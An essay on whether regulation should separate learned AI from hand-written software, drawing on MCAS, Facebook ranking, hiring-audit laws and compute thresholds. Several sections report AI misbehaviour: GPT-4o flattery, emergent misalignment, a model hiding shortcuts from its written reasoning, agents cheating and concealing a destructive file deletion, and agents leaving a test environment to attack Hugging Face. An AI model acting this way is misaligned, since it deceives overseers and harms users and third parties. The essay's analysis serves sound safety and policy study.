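Tracing shows that software meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves can be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had a hand-written function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. That version could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a measurement of the forces on the aircraft was also high. The engineers later extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the force measurement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

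The final version relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. While that sensor's reading stayed high, it could activate again five seconds after each correction by the pilot. Each full activation took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor's readings were wrong by about 21 degrees. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

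MCAS did what its requirements called for on both flights. A reviewer could have traced every line of its code to a requirement and found nothing wrong. The mistakes were in Boeing's safety assessment, which assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing hadn't simulated the sensor failure that could cause one. The same failure set off several other warnings in the cockpit, so the pilots had much more to deal with than pilots in Boeing's tests had.

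Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification is right. Verification is much harder for learned systems, but validation can fail for any system. Putting pilots in a simulator and feeding the aircraft a false sensor reading would have exposed the flaw in MCAS, and that test doesn't depend on how the software was made.

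The written specification did help with the repair, because Boeing could identify exactly what was wrong and change it. The new MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilot. Even so, US regulators kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while they checked the changes. If a neural network had learned to push the nose down, engineers might never have been sure what had triggered it.

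### Behaviour that nobody listed

Unlike the runway finder, a general-purpose model has no single task, so its developer can't define the operating conditions that learning assurance starts from. Some developers do write specifications of a sort. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and a February 2025 version included an instruction not to flatter users. OpenAI can't trace that instruction to any part of a model. It can only train the model to follow it and test the results.

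On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was far too agreeable. It praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had changed several things at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among those it used to decide on a release, and it released the new version.

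An aviation engineer would recognise part of this failure, because a requirement existed and no test covered it. Tracing each requirement to a test is meant to catch such gaps, and OpenAI could have written tests for each clause of its Model Spec. The other part is harder to fix this way, because training a model on user feedback can change how it answers questions about medicine, whereas adding a feedback button to an ordinary program does not.

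Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more extreme example of a small change with wide effects the same year. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics, but the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

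In the comparison groups, training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on flawed code when the request made clear that the code was for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was just as flawed, so someone who inspected only the code would have had no reason to expect different results. Few developers would train a model this way on purpose, and the 20% figure applies to questions the researchers picked. But it is hard to think of a hand-written program in which adding faulty code examples would change the answers to unrelated questions.

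Developers still run into such surprises. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to this written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

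Anyone reading only the model's written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In terms of the components of risk, the mistake made harm harder to detect. A programmer can also hide a fault by deleting an error message, but the deleted line shows what happened. Google found its mistake because it measured the model's actions as well as its written reasoning.

Developers now test for broad kinds of unwanted behaviour because they can't list every instance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". These tests resemble learning assurance more than requirements tracing, but without a defined set of conditions, nobody can calculate how much the tests have missed.

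### How much learned models differ

General-purpose models differ in how often they misbehave, which weakens the case for treating them alike because they lack a specification. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news report on the tracker (Faisal, 2026), describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

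| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Even among the Google models in the table, the highest is about eight times the lowest. A company that gave each model 1,000 tasks like these could expect about 8 cheating runs from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact figures are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models could easily change. But this uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

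A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five of the leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, OpenAI agents trying to score well on a cybersecurity benchmark left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

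A low rate of cheating in single-agent tests may not hold when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Among those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The model's weights were the same in each case, so a certificate based on how it behaves alone could be badly misleading.

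These rates also measure probability, not severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post more about dramatic incidents than dull ones, so the true share of severe incidents may well be lower.

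Even a hand-written program can meet its target in an unwelcome way. Suppose a hospital uses one to search for the surgery timetable with the shortest average wait. If the program can leave patients unscheduled and counts only those it schedules, the timetable it picks might leave out the patients who need the longest operations. Programmers call this a badly chosen objective, and they can fix it by adding a condition. But the scheduler can only choose among timetables, whereas a general-purpose agent may delete files, send messages or buy things. Its developers can't list all the loopholes in advance because they can't list all the actions.

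Dario Amodei, whose company makes Claude, argues that this variation is largely a matter of choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and by the societies that govern it. He has an obvious interest in claiming that careful developers make safer models, but Gray Swan's results are consistent with that claim. The results also mean that we can't tell much about whether a system will cheat just from knowing that it is a large learned model. A rule that requires developers to measure such behaviour and act on the results would distinguish between these models, whereas the definition of AI puts all 20 in the same group.

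### Facebook's ranking weights

Some systems that affect enormous numbers of people combine learned predictions with numbers that people choose. In 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in order to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. Learned models estimated how likely each user was to react to a post in various ways. Staff then decided how much each kind of reaction should count. In simplified form,

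score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(emoji reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

where each P is a learned probability and each w is a weight that people set. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "angry" for 5, and a substantial comment for 30.

In an invented example with two posts, the models predict that a cousin's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, no chance of an angry reaction and a 0.5% chance of a comment. For a misleading story about a politician, they predict a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 0.8% chance of a comment.

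| Post | Like | Angry reaction | Comment | Total with anger at 5 | Total with anger at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Misleading story | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Lowering the points for anger from 5 to zero puts the photo first instead of the story, even though the predictions stay the same and may be perfectly accurate.

Something like this happened on Facebook itself. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the company's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook reduced the weight given to angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their overall activity didn't fall.

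Changing the weight reduced the harm, so the weight was one of its causes, but not the only one. A formula without learned predictions could have rewarded posts that had already made many people angry, but it couldn't have picked out the new posts most likely to anger each user. The models made the weight much more effective, and both had larger effects because Facebook had billions of users. Political parties and publishers also told the company that they had begun posting more negative material because it did better, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

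The hand-written part was easy to read and change, yet Facebook took years to stop rewarding anger. A regulator who examined only the learned models might have tested their accuracy and found nothing wrong, much as Optum's cost predictions passed accuracy tests. One who examined only the hand-written weights would have seen the number 5 without knowing which posts it promoted. The useful test was to change the weight and measure what people then saw, which required access to the whole system.

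The EU's Digital Services Act regulates such systems by their function. It covers recommender systems whether or not they learn, and requires platforms to disclose the main criteria these systems use. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*).

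### Thresholds of compute and capability

Lawmakers have accepted that "learned" is too broad a category for the largest models, and have added thresholds for training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations and imposes some duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

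Developers can estimate the total for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word pieces in the training data

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion word pieces takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold but below California's. Later stages of training add to these totals. Fitting the housing association's three-factor score to a few thousand tenants would take perhaps a few million operations, far below both thresholds.

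Compute is a useful test because a developer can calculate it before training ends, and it is easier to apply than a test of limited controllability. It also separates large models from small regressions without requiring agreement on what counts as inference, which avoids most of the disputes over logistic regression. But compute measures the resources used to train a model, and these are becoming less closely related to what the model can do.

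In December 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable anywhere at the time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the count includes later stages of training. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

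Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less strict every year. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds annually. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵, the EU threshold, the year after. A year later it would be well under the threshold, although it could do the same harm.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued on the same day that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs by itself could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic supported the California law, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research.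 He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would catch too many companies. He wrote of a draft federal bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations, and warned that the costs would favour rich laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

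Anthropic's figures, published four days after those remarks, weaken the comparison. If a model can advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it uses less than ten times the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵. But Sacks's worry about breadth becomes more justified as computing gets cheaper, since more small companies will pass the cutoff with models that are no longer remarkable. A fixed cutoff can therefore exclude capable models that were trained efficiently and include ordinary ones that were trained wastefully.

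Regulators could measure capability directly, for example by using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set themselves common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do and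 how often they cheat.

The AI Act also has a capability test, which officials can use to designate a model below the compute threshold. The test defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, and a model could stop meeting it without becoming any safer. Hacker and colleagues also ask why discrimination or false information should count as a systemic risk only when the most advanced models produce it. They warn that the compute threshold may miss smaller systems built into critical infrastructure and include large models that few people rely on.

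A more capable model can also behave better than a less capable one. In Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated least, while one of Google's Flash models, which are its faster and cheaper ones, cheated most. A high capability threshold might cover Astra and leave out the Flash model. That could still be sensible, because a very capable model might do far more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, or if a criminal used it. But for an office choosing an agent to handle its files, the Flash model could easily be more dangerous.

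None of these thresholds can apply to a hand-written program such as MCAS, because nobody trains it. The thresholds separate large learned models from small ones, and the evidence supports that distinction much better than the broader one between learned and hand-written software. Reach is the one measure that works for both learned and hand-written software. The AI Act includes it with compute and capability among the factors for designating a model, and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users would apply equally to a feed ranked by hand.

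## How organisations respond to where the line is drawn

Regulators usually can't see from outside whether an employer or a benefits office uses a scoring tool, or how. Laws on automated decisions therefore tend to let each organisation judge whether its own systems are covered. An organisation that decides they aren't covered saves money and avoids publicity, and often nobody checks its decision.

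### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144 against employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex every year, post the results online and tell applicants that they use it. The law applies to a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" if it produces a simple output, such as a score, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. A points sheet that a committee wrote probably falls outside the law, unless the committee's work counts as data analytics.

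The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total in which a model's score counts for 51% and an interview for 49%. If the employer swaps the two percentages, the law no longer applies. But if the model's scores run from 1 to 10 and interviewers almost always give 7 or 8 out of 10, the model decides most of the ranking under either weighting. Even after the swap, the model's score can change an applicant's total by 4.4 points, while the interview rarely changes it by more than 0.5.

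For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and they found audits from 14 of those, still about 5%. Most of the sample were firms that hire Cornell graduates, so shops and restaurants may behave differently.

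According to the researchers, nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites are breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a tool of this kind, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It may also send its notices by e-mail, or have put everything on a page that the students missed. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

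Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up e-mails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't the kind the law covers.

The published results also look selective. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so if 50% of men and 38% of women reach the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.76. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors had told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. That may have been sensible for the client, because the city can fine an employer at most $547,500 a year by the researchers'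 calculation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost much more.

Employers seem to have avoided New York City's law mainly by saying their tools have too little influence on decisions to be covered, rather than by pointing to how the tools were built. The city had widened the range of techniques covered by dropping a condition that developers must have refined the tool with training and testing data or a similar method, according to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*. Coverage still depends on a tool's influence, so two employers can use identical models and only one will need an audit. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, however it was built and whatever the employer says about its use.

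Better wording might not have helped much, given how the city enforced the law. New York State's comptroller examined enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

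### California's count of zero

A 2023 California law requires the state to list the high-risk automated systems its agencies use. The law covers the same techniques as New York City's but drops the word "substantially". A system is high-risk if an agency uses it to assist or replace a discretionary decision with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on someone's education, health care or treatment by the criminal justice system.

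Officials asked 204 agencies about high-risk systems for the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). None of the 198 agencies that replied reported one.

CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, reported that California's prisons were using COMPAS to score inmates. The state's unemployment agency had paused 1.1 million people's benefits over the 2020 end-of-year holidays after fraud-scoring tools from Thomson Reuters flagged their claims, and a state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. Jonathan Porat, chief technology officer of the California Department of Technology, told CalMatters that it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that his department knew only what they reported. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises agencies that are unsure what the law means to ask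 their own lawyers.

The inventory concerned recent use, so the unemployment agency may have had an innocent explanation if it had stopped using the fraud scores, but it wouldn't say whether it still used them. That explanation doesn't fit the prisons, which had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

The second inventory, published in June 2026, used the same definition and lists six systems in use, including COMPAS, a Thomson Reuters fraud tool, software that watches students during exams and a detector of AI-written essays. The technology department says it found more because it evaluated agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with them to ask about their systems. The definition's wording may have given agencies room to report nothing, but it can't be the whole reason the first inventory listed no systems, because the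 department later found six under the same wording.

One of the six shows how broadly an agency can read the definition. The prisons reported a parole tool that combines a person's risk score with the seriousness of a violation to recommend a sanction. Another part of the tool uses ratings for things like housing and employment to recommend whether to end someone's parole. Much of this sounds like a hand-written table, although one input is a risk score based on data.

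According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), six other agencies reported systems and then withdrew them. All six said the systems had no material effect on any individual. The health care agency added that its funding portal used no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". This is the clearest example here of an organisation citing the technique a system uses to take it outside a law's scope. But nothing suggests that the agency designed the portal with the law in mind, and by its own account the portal would have been exempt anyway because it had no such effect.

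The word "discretionary", which appears in both laws, may exclude more hand-written systems than the list of techniques does. If a statute tells officials exactly when to stop a payment, a program that stops it does not replace anyone's discretion. An agency could argue this about a program like Robodebt, and perhaps about MiDAS.

New York State's inventory used a much broader definition, covering any machine-based system that directly affects the public by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include most hand-written rules. Agencies again reported their own systems, and New York Focus, a news site, found that several high-profile programs were missing. New York City also relies on its agencies to report the tools they use, according to City & State (2026), although a city spokesperson said this year's list was the longest yet.

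### Banks and logistic regression

Organisations can also try to change where the line is drawn before it applies to them. When the European Commission published its guidelines on the definition of AI in February 2025, the news service MLex reported that the guidelines excluded logistic regression, as the financial sector had requested. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) names banks as the most notable of those who asked for this. Banks had an obvious interest in the exclusion because credit scoring is a high-risk use.

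The report doesn't establish that the request caused the exclusion, and lawyers still disagree about whether the guidelines exclude logistic regression. Banks may have had a fair argument, since supervisors already check many of their models. But if the request influenced the text, part of the line reflects who asked for it rather than how often credit scores based on logistic regression do harm.

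### Has anyone switched to a simpler technique?

Critics of narrow definitions, including Renda and Engler, predicted that developers would choose simpler techniques to avoid regulation. Nobody appears to have documented a case of this. The closest example is an employer that told the Cornell researchers it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York City. It gave up the tools there and didn't say that it had replaced them with a hand-written score.

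This is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. The EU's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so developers have had little reason to redesign their systems yet. In New York City, an employer can leave the law's scope by giving a score less weight, which is far cheaper than replacing the model. A switch would also be hard to detect, because a company that chose a points table over a neural network could say it wanted something easier to explain, and that might well be true.

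Once the EU duties apply, a researcher could look for signs that companies are switching techniques to avoid them. If EU lenders moved from complex models to written cut-offs faster than lenders in countries without such a law, and did so mainly for uses on the high-risk list, avoidance would be a likely explanation. Colorado's law, which applies from January 2027, is a useful contrast because a company gains much less there by switching technique.

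### Bank models in the United States

American bank supervisors were dealing with a similar problem long before the current AI laws. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or misreports its finances because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance covered quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, whether regressions or neural networks, and could cover methods whose inputs were experts' judgments.

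The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced the earlier guidance in April 2026. Two other agencies issued the same text. The new text defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The definition therefore depends partly on technique, but the guidance has no special category for learned models.

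If a bank used the two housing score sheets to decide on small loans, the statistician's sheet would be based on statistical theory but the committee's would not. Using either sheet takes only simple arithmetic, though, so the bank could argue that neither is a model.

For the models it does cover, the guidance bases the amount of checking on inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk rises with a model's complexity, its assumptions and problems in its data. Materiality combines how much business depends on the model with what the bank uses it for. Suppose a bank uses one regression to choose who gets a leaflet about savings accounts and a very similar one to approve $20 billion of mortgages. The bank may only need to list the leaflet model and watch for changes in its use. For the mortgage model, independent experts with enough authority to force changes should examine the design, compare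 predictions with what borrowers later did, and keep checking after the bank starts using it.

The guidance also recommends comparing predictions with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgment. The housing authorities Johnson and Zhang describe never ran this test on their categories. The test works for any rule whose results someone can observe later.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has detailed advice about its old regression models and much less about a language model that summarises loan applications, though the agencies say the bank's general risk controls should still cover such tools. The agencies plan to ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*.

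Examiners' findings about individual banks are mostly confidential, so it is hard to tell how well banks followed the older guidance. The agencies also give no figure for its cost. Their revisions suggest that banks found it burdensome, since the agencies cite industry feedback and now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the previous threshold was $1 billion and describes the new definition of a model as narrower. Supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of its models makes the bank unsafe or breaks the law.

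After 15 years, regulators whose rules had a broad scope decided to exclude more simple tools and smaller banks. This somewhat supports the worry that broad rules burden ordinary software. However, the regulators could cut the burden partly by raising the size threshold, which applies equally to every technique.

### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government sets the scope of its rules by the kind of decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a department automates all or part of an administrative decision. According to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the directive covers "artificial intelligence (AI) or other automated systems", so a department can't avoid it by using hand-written rules instead of a learned system.

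The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire about the project, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the duties at each level as proportionate to the impact. From level 2 upwards, for example, the department must have other experts review the system. It must also tell people beforehand that it automates the decision, and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. Moving a program to a different server doesn't count as a significant change, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

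A Canadian department that built a system like Australia's Robodebt today would have to assess it and publish the result before sending any debt notices. A similar rule in Australia might have alerted journalists or welfare lawyers to Robodebt's income averaging in 2015. But Canadian departments fill in the assessment questionnaire themselves, and Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite their own lawyers' advice.

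The directive covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued guide on the scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Older government software is more likely to run on written rules, so the cutoff probably exempts some of the rule-based systems that the directive's broad definition would otherwise cover.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the national police, the veterans' department and the employment and transport agencies among the organisations that have completed assessments, which shows that quite different organisations can use the process. The list doesn't show how many systems should have been assessed but weren't, a figure also missing for New York City. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive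 on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, includes scope, peer review and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges, so the broad definition hasn't ended arguments about what the directive covers.

Canada doesn't seem to have published the cost of this wide scope either. The only estimates available for comparison are for a 2024 California bill that would have made agencies evaluate the risks of algorithms behind important decisions. CalMatters reports that legislative staff expected it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and eventually billions. Even $200 million a year would be more than $33 million for each of the six systems that California now lists. Either the staff expected agencies to have many more systems, or their estimate was far too high.

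### Scope and the power to inspect

None of this evidence compares a narrow law with a broad one under the same conditions. New York City imposes public audits on private employers, while California only asks agencies to describe their systems for an inventory, and no one has measured whether either reduced harm. A difference between counts under two definitions could come entirely from how hard officials looked, which is how California's count rose from zero to six.

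The evidence shows that organisations can also avoid a use-based test. An employer can say that a score was only one factor in a decision, just as a developer might say that a regression isn't AI. The employer's claim may be harder to check, because an inspector can read a model's documentation but has to watch managers at work, or compare their decisions with the scores, to learn how much they rely on the scores.

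Limited staff also changes the value of a broad scope. In the earlier example of 60 learned systems and 40 hand-written ones, of which 20 are dangerous, suppose a regulator can inspect 30 systems a year, chosen at random from those the law covers.

| Where the dangerous systems are | Found under a law on learned systems only | Found under a technique-neutral law |
|---|---|---|
| 12 learned, 8 hand-written | 6 | 6 |
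| 18 learned, 2 hand-written | 9 | 6 |
| 6 learned, 14 hand-written | 3 | 6 |

If hand-written and learned systems are equally likely to be dangerous, the same number of inspectors will find no more dangerous systems under the broad law than under the narrow one, because they have more systems to check. The broad law does better only if hand-written systems are dangerous more often than learned ones, or if the regulator gets more inspectors. A regulator could do better than in any of these cases by starting with the systems that affect the most people most seriously, but it would need a list of systems that didn't depend on their owners' judgment.
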